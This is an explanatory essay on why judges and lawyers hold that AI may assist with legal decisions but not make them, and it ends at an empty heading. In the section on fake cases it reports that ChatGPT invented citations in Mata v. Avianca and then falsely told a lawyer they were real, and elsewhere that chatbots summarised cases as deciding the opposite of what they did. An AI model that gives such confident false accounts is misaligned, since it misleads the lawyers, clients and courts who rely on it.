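# Why judges and lawyers say AI may assist with legal decisions but not make them

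## What a legal decision is and how AI can take part in one

A legal decision is a choice that settles someone's legal position or commits a client. A judge makes one by giving judgment or passing sentence, and an arbitrator, a private decision-maker the parties have agreed to use instead of a court, makes one by issuing an award. A lawyer makes one by advising a client or filing a document in court. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do much of the work that leads up to such a choice. Under most court rules, and in the view of most judges and bar associations, AI may research, summarise and draft, but a person must decide. How clear that line is depends on what counts as deciding.

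### The steps of deciding a case

Adjudication means making a binding decision in a dispute by applying the law to the facts. The judge has five jobs, though she seldom does them in order. She finds the facts, choosing between accounts when the parties disagree. She identifies the legal rule that governs those facts, and she applies it. If the claimant wins, she chooses a remedy, such as a sum of money. She also gives reasons, so that the loser can see why he lost and a higher court can check her work.

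Suppose a woman in England buys a used car from a dealer, and the gearbox fails seven weeks later. The dealer refuses to repair it, so she pays a garage £500 and sues him for the money. He replies that he warned her about the gearbox before she bought the car. The rule is easy to find. A car that a dealer sells to a consumer must be of satisfactory quality, but a defect he specifically pointed out before the sale does not count against him. Applying the rule is harder, because a worn gearbox may be normal in an eleven-year-old car. The court could award her the whole £500, or less if the garage put new parts into an old machine. But the case depends mostly on what the dealer told her before the sale, which nobody wrote down.

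The steps also overlap. Whether the car was "satisfactory" depends partly on the gearbox and partly on the law. Lawyers call this a mixed question of law and fact. Anthony D'Amato's *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?* (1977) gives the example of whether a driver behaved "negligently". A legal system could leave such questions to the people who find the facts or give them to a machine along with the questions of law. D'Amato, a law professor at Northwestern University, thought either arrangement could work, but the choice determines how much of the decision the machine makes.

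A lawyer follows much the same steps for a different purpose. The buyer's lawyer estimates what a court would do, advises whether £500 is worth pursuing, and chooses which facts to present. She openly takes one side, and her client can refuse her advice. A judge's order binds both parties, whether or not they agree to it, and the state will enforce it. An opponent and a judge usually have a chance to catch a lawyer's mistake in a court filing before it affects the result, but neither of them sees bad advice not to sue.

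### Six degrees of involvement

AI can take part in the car case at any of six points, from searching for the law to producing an order that no person has read.

| Degree | What the system does | What the judge still does |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Finds the consumer statute and earlier rulings on worn gearboxes | Reads them and does everything else |
| Summary | Condenses the messages, the advert and the garage's report to one page | Finds the facts, working partly from that page |
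| Draft | Writes up the judgment once the judge has settled who wins and why | Decides first, then corrects the text |
| Recommendation | Proposes £500 for the buyer, with reasons | Weighs the proposal and reaches her own decision |
| Decision with human review | Produces a finished judgment for the buyer | Checks it, and may change or reject it before it takes effect |
| Decision without review | Issues the order for £500 | Nothing, unless the dealer appeals |

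AI is assistive when it prepares material, up to and including a recommendation, for a person who then decides. A decision is automated when an order takes effect without a person having judged the case. Few people dispute that a search tool only assists, or that a machine has decided the case when nobody looked at the order before it was sent out. They disagree about the uses between these two.

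Whether AI makes a legal decision depends partly on what "making a decision" means. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) distinguished a narrow sense, selecting a course of action, from a broad sense that includes the investigating and weighing beforehand. A judge who receives a recommendation still makes the decision in the narrow sense, because she does the selecting, but the machine may have begun making it in the broad sense when it wrote the summary. Suppose the dealer once sent the buyer a text message mentioning "a bit of noise in third gear", and the one-page summary leaves it out. A judge who relies on that page has no way of knowing that the dealer's best evidence is missing.

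Moor also distinguished the ability to decide from the power to decide, which is the authority to make one's choice count. Many people could make a president's decisions, but only the president has the authority to make them. A system that recommends £500 may have the ability to decide, but it gets the power only when a court lets its output take effect. Those who say that a human must decide are mostly talking about power. Their critics focus on influence and worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A judge who approves every draft judgment in ninety seconds has the power to decide but may have little influence on the outcome.

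European lawyers have the same difficulty sorting systems into two groups. In *AI Systems in Judicial Decision-Making*, Strikaitė-Latušinskaja (2025) contrasts AI that supports a judge with AI that replaces one. The second group includes systems that issue binding decisions with "minimal or no human involvement". Because "minimal" is vague, a decision that a human reviews could fall in either group, depending on how much reviewing the human does. The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, which drafts awards for a person to check and sign, is a borderline case. Strikaitė-Latušinskaja explains that the European Union's AI Act classes systems as high-risk even if they only assist a judicial authority in researching and interpreting facts and law, or in applying the law to a set of facts, and the final decision must stay with a person.

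D'Amato would have drawn the line in yet another place. He imagined a computer that takes in the facts and returns the winner, and argued that it would be no more of a decision-maker than a shelf of law books, because both sides could run the program in advance. In the car case, they would learn that the buyer wins if the dealer gave no warning and loses if the dealer gave one. They would then argue only about whether there was a warning, and a human would settle that. On this view, a machine can apply the law from start to finish without deciding the case. The view is defensible for disputes about who said what, but it works much less well when the parties agree on every fact and disagree about whether an old gearbox is "satisfactory".

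### How three kinds of system reach an answer

A rule-based expert system applies rules written by people in the form "if A, then B". In the car example, a programmer might write that if the seller is a trader, the fault made the car unsatisfactory, and the seller did not point the fault out before the sale, then the buyer has a claim. The program typically works backwards from the question, asks the user for each fact it needs, and gives an answer together with the rules that led to it. TAXMAN, an early legal example, classified company reorganisations under the United States tax code and, in D'Amato's description, returned a plain yes or no. In the 1980s a team at Imperial College London turned the British Nationality Act into a rule-based program. Anyone can check the steps in such a program, but a word like "satisfactory" causes difficulty because somebody must either write more rules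 for it or type in the answer.

Statistical prediction starts from the results of past cases. D'Amato's own design, which he only sketched, used multiple regression, a method for estimating how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome. Researchers would code the reported cases of a jurisdiction as lists of facts, perhaps fifty to a case, and mark each case +1 if the plaintiff had won and −1 if the defendant had. In its simplest form the fitted equation would be

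score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

where each x is 1 if a certain fact is present and 0 if it is absent, each b is the weight that the past cases give to that fact, and b₀ is a starting value. A positive score means that the plaintiff wins and a negative score that the defendant does, while a score near zero means that the precedents are divided. To try it on the car with invented weights, start at 0.1, add 0.6 because the fault appeared within six months, and subtract 0.9 if the dealer gave a warning. Without the warning the score is 0.7 and the buyer wins easily. With it the score is −0.2 and the dealer wins a fairly close case.

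Such a number measures how closely a case resembles earlier ones and comes without reasons. It also depends on the information people enter. D'Amato saw that a program might find a link between winning and the number of letters in a party's name, so he wanted trained lawyers to read every opinion and remove the irrelevant facts.

A large language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a request. In training, it learns to predict which words are likely to come next, and further training steers it towards useful answers. A user can paste in the whole file and ask for a judgment without first writing consumer law as rules or coding the buyer's messages as ones and zeros. The model will return a judgment with findings of fact, law, a remedy and reasons. D'Amato assumed that no computer could tell true accounts of events from false ones, so his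 machine needed a jury to decide the facts first. A language model will at least compare two written accounts and choose one, though its only information about the events is what people put in the file.

The reasons a model gives are harder to trust than a printout of rules, because they may not match the computation that produced the answer. A model may also cite a nonexistent case in support of its answer, an error known as a hallucinated citation. David Berry (2024), in *Judging Computation*, attributes the opacity of these systems partly to the hidden data behind them and partly to the difficulty of following their processing.

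Developers now also build language models into agents, which pursue a goal through many steps on their own. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (Kardeş, Göksu and Yaylalı, 2026) contrasts agents with older systems that needed a person at every critical decision point. An agent with the car file could go from research to a finished judgment without stopping. The court would decide how far it goes before a person steps in.

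### McCarthy, Weizenbaum and D'Amato

People were arguing about computer judges long before any machine could act as one. John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", asked what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer, and answered "nothing". His question rests on the assumption that judging consists of knowledge and that people can put that knowledge into words. If that is true, programmers can supply whatever a computer judge lacks.

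Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had reason to distrust this. In the mid-1960s he wrote DOCTOR, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning a patient's statements back into questions. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Some psychiatrists suggested such programs might one day handle several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum was appalled, and in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he called even asking the question about judges a "monstrous obscenity".

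In a passage that Moor reprints, Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and may even get some of them right, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He held that a computer learns about the world in a different way from a human being, so its intelligence must stay alien to a certain range of human affairs. McCarthy, reviewing Weizenbaum's book, took it to say that machines could never reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum (1976) denied this in *A Response to John McCarthy* and pointed to a page where he had written that he saw no way to put a bound on a computer's intelligence. He also feared what treatment by a machine does to the person who receives it. Surgeons have to see a patient as an object while they cut, he wrote, but nobody should lead the patient to see himself as one. He was writing about psychotherapy, but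 a defendant awaiting sentence is in a similar position.

In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan summarised the book as arguing that it is wrong to give computers tasks that require a full understanding of human problems. On this argument, computers can never have that understanding, because some human experience cannot be expressed in language, and it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. Buchanan doubted that the premise about whole persons was as simple as it looked, because we sometimes want to be treated as anonymous, as when we vote. His point also applies to courts, where a judge is supposed to ignore a good deal about the person in front of her. D'Amato made a similar point by describing a judge who unconsciously favours litigants with a deferential manner, and asking whether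 anyone wanted to keep that human element.

Moor objected to the word "alien". He replied that an outsider may lack information, but an informed outsider can be perfectly competent, and a computer that never has an infection may still be good at treating one. His example was MYCIN, a rule-based program that advised doctors on antibiotics using more than 200 rules and could explain its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. For decisions with no clear right answer, in which he included judicial ones, Moor proposed testing a computer by the justifications it offers. This seriously weakens Weizenbaum's "always and necessarily", since nobody can know in advance that every justification a machine will ever give must be unacceptable. It is a weaker answer to the worry about the person being judged, which would remain even if the machine's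 reasons were excellent. Moor also held that people stay responsible for what they delegate, because "one cannot sue a computer", and that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are.

D'Amato thought Weizenbaum had overlooked money. Most people who need a psychotherapist cannot afford one, D'Amato argued, so their choice is between a computer and nothing, and he found it somewhat callous to refuse them the computer. He admitted that the comparison did not apply directly to courts, since the parties do not pay the judge. But they do pay for lawyers and delay, and he thought the worst waste was in arguments about procedure, such as whether a case is in the right court or which state's law applies. He proposed using computers for those questions first.

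To see what would be lost, he made the very large assumption, openly for the sake of argument, that scholars had made the law completely determinable, so that it held an answer to every case. He still listed serious drawbacks. Precedent would stop developing, because new decisions would only repeat old ones, and legislatures would have to make any reforms. Litigants might feel dehumanised if computers moved on from procedure to deciding the merits. He conceded that Weizenbaum might be right that a machine without empathy would produce bizarre results on the merits. He weighed these drawbacks against cheaper and quicker rulings, and a law that gives the same result whatever a litigant's race, wealth or manners.

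His proposal was milder than his title. He favoured "a combination computer-judge system", in which the computer makes the first decision and a judge may overrule it, especially where public policy is involved. A higher court could also choose to review every case that scored between −0.05 and 0.05. He excluded criminal trials, partly because a jury can acquit even when the law requires a conviction, and a computer cannot. He also thought small claims were a poor place to begin because they usually depend on disputed facts, so he would have left the £500 gearbox case to a human judge.

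## What judges say must stay with a human judge

McCarthy, Weizenbaum and D'Amato argued about computer judges without asking any judges. Researchers have since begun to ask them, and the most detailed answers come from Britain. *Interacting with AI at Work* (Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, 2025) reports discussions with 12 serving judges. Five sat on the 12-seat UK Supreme Court, one in the Court of Appeal, five in the High Court and one in the County Court.

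The judges met in three groups of two to six people, for an hour each. The researchers asked how they work now, what AI might do better, and whether people should always be involved in some tasks even if AI could do them equally well. The last question separates doubts about today's technology from objections that would remain however much it improved. One researcher sorted the transcripts into themes. Twelve judges who agreed to take part cannot show how common a view is among British judges, and the paper does not name speakers, so a striking remark may be one person's opinion. The discussions are better evidence of judges' reasons for their views.

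### The British judges' reasons

One participant said a judge answers personally for whatever a court issues in her name, so she has to check all of it. Supreme Court justices already work this way with their human assistants. An assistant may analyse earlier cases or draw up a chronology, but the justice goes back to the cases and documents and writes the judgment alone. English judicial guidance on AI applies the same principle. Scott Schlegel, an appeal judge in Louisiana, told Axios why judges should be more careful than lawyers (*May (A)I approach the bench?*, 2026): "When we sign an order, if there's something wrong in it, that's the law."

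Responsibility alone justifies only a fairly weak rule, that a judge must check a machine's draft and answer for it. She could do both without reaching the decision herself, for example by verifying every line of a machine's judgment on the gearbox and signing it. The judges needed other reasons to show that she should also make the decision.

One of these was knowing when to distrust an argument. A participant said law is "a matter of practical reasoning" and not of pure logic. A good judge notices when every step looks right but the result still looks wrong, and searches for a humane answer. Suppose the car dealer did mention the gearbox fault, but he mumbled it as a lorry went past, and the buyer nodded without hearing. On a literal reading he pointed out the fault, so she loses. A judge who finds that result wrong will ask what the warning is for. Its purpose is to let the buyer know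 about the fault before she chooses, so a warning she could not hear should not count.

The judges felt AI would lack this ability, though nobody in the groups tested it. Solovey and colleagues themselves cite evidence that chatbots, much like people, waver between the letter and the spirit of the law in hard cases. If a model could exercise this ability well, the argument from practical reasoning would be much weaker.

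Another judge had a deeper objection, first reported in *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, a later chapter by the same three authors. This judge said that a system that works on "a sort of predictive basis" is not reasoning in the way that a judgment requires. The chapter connects the remark with an old dispute in legal philosophy. Oliver Wendell Holmes, a justice of the US Supreme Court, described the law as prophecies of what courts will do, which is all that a "bad man" who wants to stay out of trouble needs to know. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that the law is equally for the "puzzled man", who is willing to do what it requires and wants to find out what that is. A judge is in the puzzled man's position. A forecast that most judges would find for the buyer is useful to the buyer's lawyer, but the judge hearing the case must still ask whether those judges would be right. Better forecasts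 would not answer this objection, because it concerns how the machine reaches its answer.

Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, gave feeling more weight in a June 2026 article on AI in *The Daily Telegraph*. According to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, he accepted that AI can help a judge work through vast quantities of material, particularly in complex fraud cases. But he wrote that it cannot empathise with human beings and their failings, and that in judging "impression as well as moral and emotional response are important". He therefore wanted people to check AI-generated material for moral sensitivity as well as accuracy. Impressions can also mislead, however, as they did D'Amato's judge who unconsciously favoured deferential litigants.

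Trial judges put most weight on finding the facts. One participant said a judge could not rely on AI to set out the facts, because they may depend on who is telling the truth. A judge who mostly hears cases of that kind called fact-finding the main part of the job in the County Court and put it "very much on the human side of the boundary". Appeal judges had less reason to keep this task from AI, because they usually receive the facts already settled. One of them found writing the facts out again "extremely tedious" and would have been glad to have a machine do it.

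John Roberts, the Chief Justice of the United States, made a similar argument in his year-end report on the federal judiciary for 2023. He wrote that judges have to gauge a defendant's sincerity when the defendant speaks before sentencing, and that a shaking hand or a moment's hesitation can matter a great deal. He added that most people still trust humans more than machines to read these signs. He also argued that appeals often involve grey areas or open questions about how the law should develop, and that AI draws largely on existing information, which can inform such decisions but not make them. He predicted that human judges would be around for a while, and that AI would significantly affect their work, particularly in trial courts.

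Neither Roberts nor the British judges offered evidence that judges are good at telling honest witnesses from liars. They showed that somebody has to assess the witness, and that a machine with only a written file is poorly equipped to do it. Their argument for human judges would be stronger if they had also shown that watching a nervous person speak makes a judge more accurate.

The judges also spoke about what helps people accept losing a case. One said that people take comfort from a human decision-maker who listens to them, and doubted that AI would ever achieve "that cathartic role". Another thought that peaceful dispute resolution depends on losers who disagree with the result but can still say the hearing was fair, understand why they lost and move on. Sumption agreed, and predicted that people will accept an adverse decision less readily if it seems to come from a machine.

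That is a prediction about litigants, and it could turn out to be false. One participant suggested instead that society might conclude, as a matter of principle, that a human being must make the decision to take children away from their families, even if "the AI would do it better". Better technology could not refute that principle, which philosophers have tried to formulate. But the judges did not regard public attitudes as fixed. One called it "a moving picture" and imagined people accepting AI judges after 15 years in which AI had decided everything else.

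The last of their reasons applies mainly to the higher courts. Five judges usually hear a case in the UK Supreme Court, and three often do in the Court of Appeal. They meet before and after the hearing to discuss their views, and one of them said "we can't have a room of robots doing that". Another said that five judges are more likely to be right than one. A simple calculation supports this. If each of five judges has a 70% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, a majority will be right about 84% of the time. Five copies of one AI model that make the same mistakes would still be right only 70% of the time. But real judges' errors are not independent either, since they have similar training and talk to each other, and a court could use several different models. The calculation is therefore a reason to have a varied panel, but not necessarily a human one.

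A participant also asked how anyone could show that AI had done better in a case where the Supreme Court had split three to two. Nobody has a correct answer to check against in such a case, so it is equally hard to show that machines are better or worse than judges at the hardest points of law.

### What the British judges would hand over

One judge in these discussions contrasted using a "cheap and cheerful AI tool" for a £500 quarrel over a second-hand car with decisions to send somebody to prison or take somebody's children into care. In the serious cases, the judge struggled to see any role for AI in reaching the decision. D'Amato would have excluded small claims from machine decision because their facts are disputed, and the County Court judge's remarks about fact-finding suggest the same conclusion. The two positions can be reconciled only if the use of AI depends on the stakes. A machine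 may be worse at resolving disputed facts, but when the sum is £500, a cheap answer that is sometimes wrong may be better than none.

Without AI, many people would get no answer at all. One participant, a judge, said that people bring about 1.5 million small money claims a year in the civil courts and that the vast majority never reach a judge. The judge thought AI could resolve many of these claims, though plenty are not simple. Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior English judge, has publicly raised the same possibility. Another participant pointed out that small claims are not worth the cost of pursuing if they need a lawyer, and that many people will never be able to afford one.

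Some judges made concessions that went beyond small claims. One thought that "having a human involved is negative" in most sentencing of minor offences, because individual judges let their own slightly subjective preferences affect the result. This is nearly the opposite of Sumption's position. A different judge would let AI grant extensions of time, since a mistake there can be reversed. One wanted AI to read the paperwork and produce a short summary with a suggested answer, and expected this to save a tenth of the working day. One wanted AI to write the three-quarters of each judgment that sets out the facts, the law and the arguments, leaving the judge to add the decision.

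These last two proposals let the judge decide but give AI a good deal of influence, since a summary can leave out the dealer's best evidence. The participants saw this danger, and one judge worried that judges would rely on AI's account of the source documents and stop reading them properly. The judge feared they would then miss the things that do not fit, which people come across when they browse through the papers.

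Several participants had lost confidence in chatbots after asking them about cases they knew well. In one judge's test, the chatbot invented citations, then summarised the correct case as deciding the opposite of what it had. The judge said the answer looked very plausible to anyone who did not already know it was wrong. One participant thought using AI for such work was so risky that "you wouldn't dream" of it. These judgements were about tools available no later than early 2025, and better tools may make them obsolete. One judge expected AI to become useful for legal research once developers had trained it on authoritative sources and made its references easy to check.

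The worry about losing skills will not disappear in the same way. As tools improve, judges have less reason to open the original documents, and a judge who rarely does the work herself may become worse at checking it. Participants were especially concerned about junior judges who use AI to generate model answers and never learn to criticise them. This is a practical reason to keep people doing tasks that a machine does well, although litigants would wait longer while judges practised.

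### American and Portuguese judges

Judges who have enthusiastically adopted AI hold much the same view. The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* summarises interviews with 13 state and federal judges from ten American states. A consortium of the Center and the Thomson Reuters Institute conducted the roughly hour-long interviews in October and November 2025. The interviewers chose early adopters of generative AI, and all 13 said that judges must remain "the deciders".

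Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* describes how interviewed judges limit their use of AI. Several compared AI to a judicial intern and gave it only questions whose general answer they already knew. Some had tried AI drafts of opinions, but only after deciding the case themselves. Others avoided it for legal research because verifying the output took as long as the research would have. Amy Cyphert, a law professor at West Virginia University who co-wrote the white paper on the interviews, said the judges were committed to "preserving the human elements of judging".

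Agreement among early adopters is stronger evidence than agreement among sceptics would be, because one would expect early adopters to give AI the most freedom. But interviews with 13 hand-picked judges cannot show what share of American judges agree. A judge who lets a chatbot settle motions also has good reason not to mention it, even in an anonymous interview. The Thomson Reuters Institute belongs to a company that sells AI tools to lawyers and courts, so it has a commercial interest in the message that judges can use AI and stay in charge.

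At a webinar reported in Butler's *Reimagining justice* (2026), Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, said she forbids her clerks to delegate core functions or judgment to any AI tool. She does use AI to turn legal jargon into plain language for people who have no lawyer and to look up procedural rules, and she instructs it to cite a rule every time or state that it does not know. Her main concern was bias, which she considers harder to detect than an invented case. Large firms publish many articles from the employer's side, she said, so a request for the legal framework in a discrimination case may return one tilted slightly toward employers. The tool has then influenced any judge who uses that framework, even if she decides the case independently.

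*Surveying Judges about artificial intelligence* (Martinho, 2024) found that Portuguese judges regarded assessing evidence, analysing arguments and deciding the case as inherently human. They believed that higher levels of automation would lead to fair outcomes only in the earlier phases of a case. They were also concerned about what Martinho calls "techno-legal positivism", roughly the risk that machines will lead courts to apply rules mechanically. The British judge who wanted AI to set out both sides' arguments was comfortable giving it a task close to the analysis that the Portuguese judges wanted to keep human. Martinho submitted the article in August 2023, so the Portuguese judges answered before most courts had any experience of language models.

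Professional bodies have made similar statements. In May 2025 a European judges' association declared in its Ljubljana Statement, quoted by Kardeş and colleagues, that AI "should never replace human judges" but could improve the administration of justice. An association's public position may differ from what its members would tell a researcher in private.

The best sample comes from the American federal courts. In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) drew 502 names at random from 1,738 serving judges, excluding the Supreme Court, and sent them a five-minute questionnaire in December 2025. Of the 502 judges, 112 (22.3%) replied. Among those who replied, 61.6% had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 5.4% used one daily and another 17% weekly. The remaining 38.4% had never used any. These figures are slightly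 uncertain, because 15 judges who reported using a tool said two questions later that they did not use AI in their work.

Legal research was the most common use of AI, at 30%. Of the 110 judges who answered a question about particular tasks, five used AI to "inform decisions" and two used it to "make decisions". The questionnaire did not define either phrase, so those two may have meant a ruling on a motion or something much smaller. Still, they chose an answer that presumably none of the 13 interviewed judges would have chosen.

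The judges' policies for their own staff varied widely:

| Policy on AI use in chambers | Share of 108 judges |
|---|---|
| Permitted and encouraged | 7.4% |
| Permitted | 25.9% |
| Discouraged but not formally prohibited | 17.6% |
| Formally prohibited | 20.4% |
| No official policy | 24.1% |

The remaining judges had no staff. In their comments, the judges agreed more than the table suggests. One who encouraged AI had a firm policy against letting it generate orders or opinions, and one who formally prohibited it let clerks use it for research on Westlaw, a legal database. A third, who permitted AI, would not let it reason or write: "In other words, we make the decision." Despite their different policies, many of these judges allowed AI for research but did the reasoning themselves.

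However, Jaitley and colleagues did not ask whether a human must decide, so the views on that point come from optional comments that only some judges wrote. For the questions they did ask, they calculate a margin of error of nine percentage points either way when half the judges give the same answer. That margin accounts for chance in sampling but not for the 390 judges who did not respond, who may have been less interested in AI or less willing to admit using it. The timing may also have affected the answers. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) appeared the day before the questionnaire went out. It described a federal judge who had blamed an intern's use of AI for a flawed opinion and then banned the technology in his chambers. Several respondents mentioned recent errors by judges, and one said they would have seriously considered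 resigning over an opinion with hallucinated citations.

### Are judges protecting their own position?

Judges invite suspicion when they conclude that nobody else can do their work, and some of their remarks add to it. A participant in Solovey and colleagues' *AI-Curiosity on the Bench* warned that lawyers who join the High Court usually take a very large pay cut, and that fewer will join if AI makes the job less fun. The Portuguese judges wanted training in AI but were less open to changes in their social and institutional role.

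The limits the British judges set for AI also follow their own work rather closely. Appeal judges would give up reciting the facts, which bored one of them, and keep writing the legal reasoning, which they enjoy. The County Court judge would keep the fact-finding. District judges hear most small claims in England, and none of the 12 participants was a district judge, so in offering those claims to a machine they were giving up little of their own work. One innocent explanation is that people understand best where their own job requires judgement. The facts are also usually settled by the time of an appeal, and copying them out is a different task from deciding whom to believe.

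The judges did not seem to feel very threatened, at least a few years ago. The Irish Times' *Judges do not believe their jobs will be taken over* (2023) reported that Irish judges doubted that AI would replace them within ten years, and that most were more concerned about poor wifi. Sumption has retired, so he has no post to lose, although he may still feel loyal to the profession.

*Judging AI* tests this more directly, in an experiment with 317 American judges recruited through the National Judicial College. Each judge read one of three randomly assigned messages about AI. One presented AI as enhancing the judge's professional role, another stressed efficiency, and the third was neutral. The first message made judges trust AI more, see it as more useful and say they were more ready to adopt it, as one would expect if judges care about their standing.

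The effects were modest. The choice of message explained about 2% of the variation in trust, 6% in perceived usefulness and 4% in the intention to adopt AI. Earlier experience with AI was the strongest predictor of the judges' attitudes, ahead of their professional identity, but it may not have caused those attitudes, because nobody assigned judges to use AI and those who liked it probably tried it first. A message about enhancing the judge's role implies that the judge will go on deciding, so a judge who sincerely objected to automated decisions would welcome it as much as one who was protecting a job. Judges trusted AI more for research and education than for sentencing, bail or parole, which fits either motive.

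The experiment therefore does not prove that self-interest explains the judges' views, and proving that would not show the views are wrong. The judges say machines are bad at practical reasoning and finding facts, which people with no stake in the answer can test. They also say that people who lose a case need a human being to hear them, but none of these researchers asked litigants about this.

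## Why lawyers must answer for work that AI has drafted

Lawyers say they must make the final decisions because of their duties to clients and the court. Their reason differs from judges' because a lawyer's mistake does not become a court order, as a judge's does. A lawyer owes her client competent and confidential service, and she must be honest with the court even when that hurts the client. *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice from the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, gives the legal reason why software cannot take over these duties. AI "has no separate legal personality", so the solicitor who uses it stays accountable for the work, however she prepared it.

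### What each duty requires

The leading American statement is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association's ethics committee issued in July 2024. It is only advisory, because each state writes its own rules and disciplines its own lawyers. The committee applied lawyers' existing duties to AI and created no new ones. English bodies have done the same, most recently the Law Society, which represents solicitors and published a practice note on 21 October 2026. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved ten days later, also cover each duty in turn, with separate guidelines for checking AI's work and for tools that record and summarise conversations.

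Suppose the woman with the failed gearbox hires a lawyer, who asks a language model for a letter of advice and a draft claim. The lawyer's first duty is competence. Under Opinion 512, she need not be an expert in AI, but she must reasonably understand what her tool can and cannot do. How much she has to check depends on the tool and the task. Here the lawyer would at least confirm that the letter's account of consumer law is correct, and notice if it was drafted without information on whether the dealer gave a warning.

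Opinion 512 accepted that lawyers might one day need AI to do some tasks competently. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, said that clients could sue professionals for negligence if they failed to use AI. According to *Law Society: You may sometimes need client consent to use AI* (Rose, 2026), the Law Society replied that this depends on what a reasonable professional would have done, and that it knew of no existing or planned duty to use AI.

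Of a lawyer's duties, independent judgment comes closest to the rule that a person must decide. Opinion 512 lets a lawyer start from an AI's analysis or draft, but she may not rely on the tool alone to advise a client or negotiate a claim. Even if the model is right that the buyer would probably win, her lawyer still has to consider whether she should sue over £500 when she hates confrontation and has already paid the garage. The Law Society suggests treating AI output as sceptically as a trainee's work. This is sensible, but a supervisor learns over months where a trainee is weak, and a trainee who is guessing often looks worried, whereas a model can describe an invented case in the same confident tone as a real one.

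The two countries differ slightly on confidentiality. Opinion 512 requires lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from what users type, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. The Law Society also expects specific consent for using client information to train AI, but suggests that the client care letter may be a good place to deal with it. It thinks a firm is unlikely to need consent to use its own secure system, which does not train on the data.

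Legal professional privilege lets a client keep her communications with her lawyer from her opponent, but she may permanently lose it if the lawyer makes them public. An English immigration tribunal said in 2026 that putting client letters into a tool such as ChatGPT places them "on the internet in the public domain". This describes the technology too broadly. According to the SRA's notice, the risk depends on the provider's terms, the settings and how the system stores data, but few lawyers would want to risk a client's privilege to test the tribunal's view.

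Candour to the court means more than checking that each case exists. An English solicitor may make only "properly arguable" points, must not mislead the court, and must mention relevant law that she knows about, including law that hurts her client. An AI draft of the buyer's claim might leave out the rule that a defect does not count against the dealer if he pointed it out, and a citation checker would not detect the omission. A lawyer who does not know the rule has not broken the duty to mention it, because that duty covers only law "of which you are aware", but she has probably failed in competence.

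Lawyers do not usually have to tell an English court that they used AI. In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, recommended keeping it that way for documents that name a lawyer who takes responsibility for them. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that the council would require witnesses of fact to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements. The difference makes sense because the court wants a witness's evidence in her own words but has never minded who first drafted a lawyer's argument.

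Finally, supervisors answer for the work of the people below them. A partner who signs a junior's brief without knowing that a chatbot wrote half of it may have breached her own duty, and the firm may have breached its duty to run effective systems for supervision. Both the American and the English guidance forbid lawyers who charge by the hour from billing for the time a task would have taken without AI, though they may charge for checking the output.

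### Fake cases and real sanctions

*Mata v. Avianca* is an early example of what can happen when lawyers don't check AI's work. Roberto Mata sued the airline in New York, saying that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight, and his lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such incidents, records ten fabricated authorities in the case. When Avianca could not find the decisions, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether they were real, and it replied that they were. The lawyers then filed what purported to be the opinions themselves. On 22 June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined them and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, and indicated that the matter would have looked quite different if the lawyers had owned up promptly.

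The English counterpart, *Ayinde* (2025), joined two cases. In the first, a barrister's claim against the London borough of Haringey cited cases that did not exist. In the second, a solicitor had relied on legal research that his client had done with AI. The High Court said that when a lawyer puts false citations before a court, referral to the regulator is likely to be appropriate. Blaming the tool is no defence. Lawyers can also be at fault without intending to deceive. In a 2026 family case that the SRA cites, the court found that an unregistered barrister had misled it with invented material, although she had not meant to.

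These warnings have not stopped the problem. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions worldwide about hallucinated content as of 29 December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By 20 July 2026 the figure was over 1,700 cases, according to Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor interviewed in Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026). The Law Gazette reported that the English regulator received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026. Judges' orders and an arbitrator's award have also drawn complaints about invented citations.

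The count is hard to interpret because it includes people representing themselves as well as lawyers, and it would rise if lawyers used AI more often, even if they were no more careless. Nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem. Paid specialist tools can also hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a test of leading legal research products in which 17% to 33% of answers contained hallucinations, though those products are now several generations old.

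A made-up case is also one of the easiest AI errors to catch, because an opponent can look it up and find that it doesn't exist. The sanctions therefore enforce the duty of candour far better than the duties of competence and independent judgment, which also apply to advice that no court sees. Legal Futures' *Competence in an AI world* (2026) criticises the SRA and the barristers' regulator for offering no practical way to assess whether a lawyer oversees AI-assisted work effectively.

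### Does the lawyer improve the work?

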